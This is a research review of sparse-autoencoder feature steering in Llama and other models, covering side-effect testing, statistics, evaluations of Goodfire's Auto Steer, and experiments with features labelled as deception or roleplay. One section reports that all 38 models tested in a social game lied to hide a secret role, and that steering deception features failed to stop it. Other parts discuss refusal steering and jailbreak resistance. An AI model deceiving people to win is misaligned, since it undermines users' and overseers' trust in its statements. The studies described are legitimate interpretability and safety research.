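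*Look Before You Steer* uses similar predictors to estimate how much strength a feature needs to raise the refusal rate by 10 points. It leaves side effects to future work. Features with closer neighbours tended to need less strength. The rank correlation between this crowding and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but no stronger than −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B, and it disappeared among the responsive features of Qwen3-8B. Even in Gemma, the predictors could only rank features. They explained almost none of the variation in required strength among features left out of the fitting.

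The neighbours of easily steered features pointed more towards refusal, so crowding seems to help steering because an edit also acts through the neighbours. But in GPT-2, crowding also went with more side effects. Choosing features that are easy to steer could therefore mean choosing ones with more side effects, unless the lower strength they need makes up for it, but neither paper tested this.

### What to test

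Until someone has tested such predictions against actual behaviour, you have to steer the model and check for side effects. The list below gives the areas where the studies above found problems and, for most of them, existing datasets.

| Area | What could go wrong | Possible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and mathematics | Wrong answers, or a preference for one answer letter | MMLU, GSM8K |
| Refusal | Harmful requests answered, or harmless ones refused | Wild Guard, XSTest |
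| Social bias | More stereotyping, including about groups unrelated to the target | BBQ, ToxiGen |
| Hallucination | Invented facts, or answers that contradict a supplied text | PreciseWikiQA, FaithEval |
| Social behaviour | Flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human traits, prolonging the chat | DarkBench |
| Moral and political answers | A shift in either direction | DecodingTrust, TwinViews |
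| The feature's neighbours | Topics that creep in through overlapping directions | New prompts based on the labels of the ten closest features |
| Your own product | Broken formats, wrong language, lost instructions | Past conversations, replayed with and without steering |

The list of behaviours to test should include at least one with no apparent link to the target, such as the political questions if you are steering for humour. The same tests should also cover the prompt you would use instead of steering, since prompts have side effects too.

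It is best to fix the list of tests before looking at any steered replies from the final test, because choosing afterwards makes it too easy to drop a test that went badly. The list should state the datasets, the number of prompts, the steering strength, and the largest acceptable loss on each measure. Duan did this for his screening test, deciding in advance that a result was "strong" if the groups differed significantly on both measures, "partial" if they differed on one, and "weak" if they differed on neither.

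A fixed list of side effects covers only the problems testers thought of. Before the final test, they can look for others by reading a sample of steered replies next to the unsteered ones and noting anything odd. They can then add what they find to the list and test for it on new prompts.

When you test many measures, some will seem to change by chance. If you run 20 independent tests at the 5% level and steering has no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence. It compares the smallest p-value (the probability of a change at least that large if steering did nothing) with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

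Holm's correction makes you less likely to report a side effect that doesn't exist, but it also makes real ones easier to miss, so finding no significant side effects doesn't show that there are none. A claim that steering is safe should require the whole confidence interval to lie within the loss you decided to accept. If every measure on the list has to meet this standard, you don't need Holm's correction for the claim, because it fails if any one measure does.

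Suppose you ask 1,000 questions with and without steering. Steering breaks 40 answers and fixes 30, so accuracy falls by 1 point. Comparing the answers question by question gives a 95% margin of about 1.6 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.6. If you decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 3 points, steering passes. If your limit was 2 points, the test is inconclusive and you need more questions.

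With 200 questions and the same rates, steering would break 8 answers and fix 6. Accuracy again falls by 1 point, but the range is now from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 2.7. "No significant change" would be true in both cases, so the phrase is of little use without the range. A better version is "accuracy fell by 1.0 point (95% interval: −2.6 to +0.6; 1,000 questions; strength 8.5)".

A test can miss rare failures. If you see no dangerous replies in $n$ independent prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For 300 prompts, that upper limit is about 1%, so a service that handles a million similar requests a day could still produce up to about 10,000 dangerous replies daily.

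## Goodfire's Auto Steer: the claims and the independent tests

In November 2024, Goodfire advised developers to keep writing careful system prompts and to use feature steering where the prompts fell short. It also claimed that features allow finer control than prompts and often make fine-tuning unnecessary, but it published little evidence for either claim. The independent tests of Auto Steer cover only part of what Goodfire promised.

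### What Goodfire published

Goodfire argued that steering gives finer control than prompting, because a prompt such as "be concise" is all-or-nothing, while a developer can turn a feature up by any amount. It illustrated this with a chart of mean response length at different strengths of steering for conciseness. Length alone is weak evidence, because a reply can get shorter by leaving out the answer. In the post, Goodfire doesn't say whether the shorter replies were still correct. Prompts can also be graded, by asking for 50, 100 or 200 words, but the post has no results for such prompts, so the chart can't show which method hits a target length more reliably.

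There is less evidence for Goodfire's claims about fine-tuning. The company called steering "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning" and claimed that it could do in minutes what would take months of training, except teach a model new facts. Its example was "Conscious Llama", a model steered with several features to discuss consciousness at length, and Goodfire's post includes a screenshot of one reply. Goodfire also suggested that a business with ten types of customer could adjust a few features for each type instead of maintaining ten prompts. Neither the post nor the two later tests of Auto Steer compared steering with a fine-tuned model or with ten prompts. AxBench did compare SAE features with fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning worked much better, but it used Google's models and not Goodfire's tool.

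When Goodfire launched Ember, it claimed that conditional steering with a refusal feature could drastically improve a model's resistance to jailbreaks "without affecting performance, latency or cost". It tested the steered model on jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, a public dataset. The announcement's text gives no figures for performance, latency or cost, and testing on jailbreak prompts doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. O'Brien and colleagues had already found that strengthening refusal features made the model much less accurate and led it to refuse many harmless requests. But they steered every reply, so their results don't refute Goodfire's claim, which concerns steering only when a condition is met.

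Goodfire's most informative experiment is partly evidence against its product. In December 2024, Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while raising a feature for pirate speech, and Claude gave each reply a single score from 0 to 100 for coherence and pirate style. A few pirate phrases appeared at a strength of 0.4, and the style changed fully at about 0.5. At 0.6, most facts were still right, but the size of the galaxy was wrong. At 1, many facts were wrong, and the model converted astronomical quantities into nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but Claude still gave the reply a high score.

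Goodfire concluded, correctly, that the judge should also have been asked to check facts. It added that nobody knew how steering damages a model's recall of facts. The example covers only one prompt and one feature, set by hand rather than by Auto Steer. But most of these strengths fall within the −1 to 1 range that Goodfire told customers was typical, so the company had seen a loss of accuracy at ordinary settings more than a year before outside researchers measured one. Three months earlier, Goodfire had written that its interventions changed the output "while minimizing model performance degradation", in a write-up that reports no test of the steered model's abilities.

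### A week-long test in January 2025

Eitan Sprejer, a researcher in Buenos Aires, ran the first independent test as a week-long project and published it as *Mind the Coherence Gap*. He wrote ten steering queries, such as "be professional" and "be creative", and tried each on 30 open-ended prompts. Twenty of these covered general topics, from quantum computers to handling rejection. The other ten were specific to the query, five that suited the behaviour and five that made it difficult. He used both models that Ember offered, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, under five conditions:

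- **Control:** the prompt alone.
- **Simple prompting:** the prompt with the steering query added at the end.
- **Auto Steer:** the original prompt, with Auto Steer's edits applied.
- **Agentic:** a search of the feature labels returned the ten closest matches, and Llama 3.3 70B chose three of them and their strengths.
- **Combined:** simple prompting and Auto Steer together.

That makes 1,500 replies per model. GPT-4o-mini rated each one from 1 to 5 for coherence and for behaviour. On the behaviour scale, 3 meant no change from the ordinary model and 1 meant the opposite of what the query asked for.

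Simple prompting matched or beat Auto Steer for most behaviours without reducing coherence, whereas Auto Steer lowered it by about 0.6 points. Combining the two produced the target behaviours most strongly, especially humour and imagination, but coherence still fell. In one extreme case, Sprejer steered for creativity and asked for a story about a magical forest, and the reply began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas". Other replies were grammatical but drifted off the subject, or had the right style but conveyed nothing.

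In the agentic method, a language model read ten labels and picked both the features and the strengths, a simpler procedure than Goodfire's. On the 70B model, it generally beat Auto Steer on both behaviour and coherence, which suggests that part of the problem lay in Auto Steer's choices and not in steering itself. The result doesn't show whether Auto Steer chose worse features, worse strengths or both. Sprejer described all his numbers as directional and noted that Goodfire had updated its software since he ran the experiments.

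### The exam test of February 2026

A year later, Sprejer and colleagues ran a larger test that also measured whether the steered model still answered correctly. They took three questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, 171 in all, and told the models to reason step by step before choosing an answer. The judge rated the written reasoning for behaviour and coherence, so all three measures came from the same replies.

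They expanded the list of behaviours to 14. Ten were innocuous: funny, professional, creative, concise, empathetic, educational, skeptical, motivational, technical and diplomatic. The other four bore on safety: persuasive, emotional, authoritative and misleading. They dropped the agentic condition and kept the other four, which gave 9,576 replies per model. Here are the averages, with behaviour and coherence on a scale from 1 to 5:

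| Model and measure | Control | Simple prompting | Auto Steer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B behaviour | 2.782 | 2.981 | 3.338 | 3.860 |
| 8B coherence | 4.568 | 4.625 | 2.241 | 2.524 |
| 8B accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B behaviour | 3.089 | 3.108 | 3.571 | 3.333 |
| 70B coherence | 4.945 | 4.945 | 3.894 | 4.413 |
| 70B accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than simple prompting did, but its accuracy was about 20 points lower on the smaller model and more than 13 points lower on the larger one. Steered replies from the 8B model also averaged only slightly above 2 for coherence. Under the judge's rubric, a score of 2 means that a reader can make out some relevant ideas, but word choice and grammar repeatedly make the reply hard to follow.

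Goodfire had recommended using steering on top of a prompt, so the fairest test of its advice combines the two. On the 8B model, adding Auto Steer to the prompt raised the behaviour score by 0.88 points but lowered coherence by 2.1 points and accuracy by 13. On the 70B model, it raised behaviour by 0.23 points but lowered coherence by 0.53 points and accuracy by 8. Few customers would accept either result in a product that has to give correct answers.

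### Behaviours that suit an exam and behaviours that don't

The averages combine behaviours the unsteered models already showed with behaviours they almost entirely lacked. Answers to exam questions are already professional, technical, analytical and diplomatic, and the unsteered models scored between 3.9 and 4.9 on those four behaviours, so steering could add little. Unsteered scores for humour, emotion, empathy and motivation were only 1.0 to 1.2, and Auto Steer typically raised them to between 4 and 5.

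Accuracy divided along similar lines. With Auto Steer, the 8B model scored as follows:

| Steering query | Accuracy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 61.4% | – |
| Concise | 60.8% | – |
| Diplomatic | 60.8% | – |
| Emotional | 33.3% | 1.8 |
| Humorous | 32.2% | 1.4 |
| Educational | 24.7% | 1.7 |

The 8B model's accuracy was lowest with the "educational and accessible" query, a behaviour a tutoring company might want, and was about the same as guessing among four options. The larger model did better but unevenly, scoring 62.0% with the educational query and 36.3% with the motivational one. Adding the prompt to Auto Steer brought the 8B model back up to about 51% for both the educational and the emotional query.

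If humour, emotion, empathy and motivation each rose by about 3 points, that alone would have raised the average over all 14 behaviours by more than 0.8. The average actually rose by 0.56 on the 8B model and 0.48 on the 70B, so the other ten behaviours must have fallen by roughly half a point on average, probably because garbled answers no longer sound professional or technical. Steering towards a behaviour the model already shows may therefore reduce it.

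Auto Steer tended either to work completely or to have no effect. Individual scores clustered at 1 and 5, so almost no replies scored near an average such as 3.3.

### Is the trade-off fundamental?

Sprejer and colleagues conclude in their abstract that methods like Auto Steer face "fundamental capability-behavior trade-offs". Their experiment can't support that, because it tested only Auto Steer's default strength, which gives one point on the trade-off curve for each model. This is a fair test of the product, since most customers would have used the default, but a lower strength might have kept most of the humour and most of the accuracy. In Goodfire's pirate example, the style had fully changed at 0.5, and the facts stayed mostly correct until somewhere between 0.6 and 1. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge the problem with testing one strength in their limitations, and suggest that an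 unsuitable default could also explain why performance fell more in the 8B model.

Other work with the same SAEs shows that steering doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make a model reason before it answers. They compared feature activations on 1,000 maths problems under two prompts, one asking for the answer directly and one asking for step-by-step reasoning. They kept the features whose activations differed most, tested them one at a time, and chose the feature, layer and strength on separate validation data. They steered only at the first generated token.

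With a prompt that asked for a direct answer, this steering raised accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.7% to 88.8% on Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy on GPQA changed little. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning instead gave higher accuracy on GSM8K, 79.3% and 96.1%, but the replies were three to five times as long as the steered ones.

These gains came from making the model reason, and the models in the Auto Steer test were already reasoning. He and colleagues also steered on top of the step-by-step prompt, which is a closer comparison. Accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +4.8 points across three benchmarks and both Llama models, so a carefully tuned edit at one token can leave these models' abilities intact. But making a model joke requires steering at more than one token, and it remains possible that sustained changes of style always reduce a model's abilities to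 some degree.

### The prompt, the judge and the missing answers

The prompt in the exam test was weak, raising the 70B model's behaviour score only from 3.089 to 3.108. Llama 3.3 70B can very likely be funny when asked, so the request probably got lost among the instructions about reasoning and answer format. The paper's appendix includes the judge's instructions but not the prompt. A better prompt might have matched Auto Steer's behaviour score.

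The weak prompt also undermines one of the paper's explanations. Sprejer and colleagues attribute the damage to steering rather than to the behaviours themselves, because prompting for the same behaviours did no harm. But a prompt that hardly makes the model funny can't show whether being funny lowers exam scores. To separate the two causes, they would need a prompt that produces as much humour as Auto Steer does.

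GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, and no people checked its ratings. It also wrote the scoring criteria, under which incoherent text loses behaviour points for some behaviours but not others. For "persuasive", two of the five points depend on a clear and coherent argument, so gibberish loses marks for behaviour as well as for coherence. For "emotional", all five points depend on feeling, empathy and warmth, so a reply that just piles up emotional words could score well. This may partly explain the high behaviour scores in replies with coherence below 2.

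Accuracy has a similar problem. The researchers told the model to mark its answer with a tag and counted any reply without a valid tag as wrong. They report that missing tags correlated strongly with incoherent text. This scoring is reasonable for judging the product, since a customer would get no usable answer either way. It is less suitable for testing their claim that steering disrupts the model's reasoning, because it doesn't separate bad reasoning from bad formatting. The 24.7% accuracy for "educational" could mean that the model was guessing, or that it often left out a valid tag but answered well when it included one.

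The same scoring rule also inflates the correlation between coherence and accuracy, because it counts incoherent, untagged replies as wrong. The correlation was about 0.3 on both models, and Sprejer and colleagues take it as confirmation that incoherence predicts lost reasoning. Even if the scoring rule had no effect, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy.

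Reusing the questions matters little for the main result. Each method answered the same 171 questions 14 times, so the 2,394 answers aren't independent. Even in the worst case, where they count as only 171 answers, the 95% margin on the difference in accuracy between Auto Steer and prompting is about 10 points for the 8B model and 8 for the 70B. The observed losses of 20 and 13 points are well outside that margin. The 8-point loss for the combined method on the 70B model is right at the edge. The 1- and 2-point advantages of prompting over the control could easily be luck, as could the order of the three worst behaviours on the 8B model.

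Two statements in the paper don't match its table. The introduction puts the combined method's median coherence at about 2 for both models, but the table gives a mean of 4.41 on the 70B. With a median of 2, at least half of the replies score 2 or less, so the mean can't exceed 3.5 even if all the others score 5. The median of 2 probably applies only to the 8B model. The paper also reports that the combined method raised the behaviour score on the 8B model by 0.88 points over the control, but that is the gain over simple prompting. The gain over the control is 1.08.

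On the 70B model, adding the prompt to Auto Steer raised coherence and accuracy but lowered the behaviour score from 3.57 to 3.33. The drop has no obvious explanation, since the prompt asks for the behaviour being scored, such as being funny. If the researchers ran Auto Steer again for the combined condition, it may have returned different features or milder values. Comparing the stored edits could settle this.

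### Why the two tests disagree about behaviour

In the January 2025 test, prompting matched or beat Auto Steer on behaviour. In the exam test, Auto Steer beat prompting by 0.36 points on the 8B model and 0.46 on the 70B. Both tests used the same two models and the same judge, so the difference in results must come from the tasks, the prompts, the scoring or the software.

The tasks seem the most likely cause. A request for a story about a cat leaves plenty of room for humour, and a model is unlikely to miss an instruction to be funny at the end of it. When the request is an exam question with a required format, a model trained to follow instructions will concentrate on the answer and has little room to be funny. Auto Steer changes the model's internal vectors whatever the task, so it can force humour into a reply about tax law. This would raise its behaviour score and lower its accuracy,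 which matches the pattern in the table.

The scales also differ. The earlier one measured change from the unsteered model, with 3 meaning no change, while the later one measured how much of the behaviour was present. An unsteered answer could get 4.9 for being professional on the later scale, so the average depends heavily on which behaviours the researchers included. The earlier judge also gave one overall rating, which it might have lowered for a plainly broken reply. Such a reply would score higher under criteria that award points for emotional language separately.

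Goodfire's software updates could have contributed too, by making Auto Steer either stronger and more damaging or weaker and less damaging. Sprejer released code and raw scores for the first test, and he and his colleagues released code and results for the second. Anyone with the replies from both tests could use a cheap model to rate them all on both scales, which would separate the effect of the scoring from the other differences between the tests.

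However, Auto Steer lowered coherence in both tests, by 0.6 points on open-ended prompts and by 1.1 to 2.4 points on exam questions.

Goodfire doesn't appear to have publicly replied to either test. The nearest thing to a response is Balsam's later remark that features in the old demo often worked only within a narrow range of strengths, though he wasn't talking about Sprejer's results. Goodfire withdrew the API in the month the exam paper came out, but nothing connects the two events.

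### Deception features and claims of consciousness

Researchers have also used Ember in experiments, and some much-discussed findings depend on it. The best known comes from *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), by Berg and colleagues. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to keep focusing on its own focus, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. Through Goodfire's API, they steered with six features whose labels concerned deception and roleplay, at strengths from −0.6 to 0.6.

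Suppressing any one of the features made the model answer yes nearly every time, and amplifying it made that answer much rarer. In a further test, the researchers picked two to four of the features at random in each trial and set them together. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and 16% of 50 with them amplified. The same steering produced no claims of experience after a prompt about Roman history or with no preparatory prompt, which counts against the explanation that steering just makes the model more likely to say yes. One possible explanation is that the model's usual denials are themselves roleplay, which suppressing the roleplay features removes.

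To check that the features were related to honesty, Berg and colleagues steered with them on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and suppression scored higher in 28 of 29 categories. Interpreting this gap requires the unsteered model's score. If that is also near 0.44, the gap comes entirely from amplification lowering the score, perhaps by damaging the model, as when O'Brien and colleagues lowered TruthfulQA scores by amplifying a refusal feature. Berg and colleagues also steered only with features related to deception or roleplay. Steering with random features at the same strengths would show how much any disturbance changes the answers.

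A smaller study, *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), couldn't stop a model from lying by steering what may be one of the same features. It tested 38 models in a social game where the model secretly leads one team and wins more easily if it denies this. All of them lied at least once. The researchers then used Goodfire's dashboard to steer Llama 3.3 70B with features labelled as related to deception, using more than 100 across their experiments. The model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the Slugmaster, the secret leader. One feature, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", has the same label as one of Berg and colleagues' six, and setting it to −1 or +1 didn't stop the lie. Steering features about bananas did keep bananas out of the conversation.

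DeLeeuw and colleagues seem to have adjusted the features one by one, which may not have been enough to prevent lying. In 2024, Goodfire had noticed that raising a single feature was normally enough to add a behaviour, but that preventing one often required pushing several features below zero. It suspected that later layers restore removed features. But Berg and colleagues changed the answers about consciousness by suppressing single features as well as groups, so adjusting features one by one can't be the whole explanation. The studies also used different strengths, and DeLeeuw and colleagues' setting of −1 is outside the range that Berg and colleagues considered stable. The tasks differed too, because lying helped the model win DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, and the question about consciousness gave it no such incentive.

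The label may also be misleading. A feature that fires on text about deception may not be one the model uses when it deceives, and the banana result fits the general finding that topics are easier to steer than conduct. If the label is misleading, a result that rests on "deception features" is only about features that a language model labelled that way, and the interpretation of the consciousness experiment is much less secure. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and some of their models played only a few games, so the findings can't settle the question.

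Reading features worked better than steering with them. On 149 prompts about insider trading, the overall pattern of activations in Goodfire's SAEs separated the replies that went along with the trade from those that refused.

McKenzie and colleagues also used Ember in their work on self-correction, running its contrastive search to find their 26 features. But they steered with the public SAE, so other researchers can repeat that step more easily.

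### What researchers can still repeat

Nobody outside Goodfire can run Auto Steer on a new query now that the API is gone. But the SAEs for layer 19 of the 8B model and layer 50 of the 70B model are still available, and experiments by He and colleagues show that they work for steering without Ember. Researchers can therefore still repeat many of the findings above, though with some obstacles.

The biggest difficulty is knowing which features to use. Auto Steer returned a list of features and values for each query. If the published results of the exam test include those lists, anyone can apply them to the same models and test a range of steering strengths, which Sprejer and colleagues did not do. Without the lists, researchers would have to rebuild the tool from the four steps described in its documentation, and a failure of the rebuilt version would be weak evidence about the original.

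The original feature labels are also hard to obtain. Goodfire's download page for the model refers users to the Ember software for the labels, but that software depended on the service Goodfire has withdrawn. Neuronpedia lists the 70B SAE, but its labels may not match the ones customers saw. Berg and colleagues identify features by label in their main results, so a replication would need the feature numbers or a convincing match for each label.

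Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the 8B SAE and 3.5% from the 70B SAE, including harmful features and dead ones, which never fire. It offered the removed features to safety researchers on request. The removals matter most for experiments on harmful behaviour.

Steering strengths also need converting. Ember's values appear to have been fractions of each feature's maximum activation, while the public SAE uses raw activations. To convert a setting of 0.5 to a raw value, you need the maximum recorded by Goodfire, which depends on the text Goodfire used. You can estimate this maximum by running the model on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the SAEs' training data, and check the estimate against a published example such as the pirate sweep, where the style should change at about half the maximum.

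The most useful repeat of the 2026 test would steer the 8B model with a fixed set of humour features at five or six strengths, ask the same 171 questions, and count wrong answers and missing tags separately. It would compare the results with those from a prompt that makes the model equally funny, and would take little computing. If the model stayed accurate at some strength where it still made jokes, the loss in the 2026 test would come from Auto Steer's default setting. If accuracy fell as soon as the jokes appeared, while the prompted model was both funny and accurate, the cause would be those features or this way of steering.
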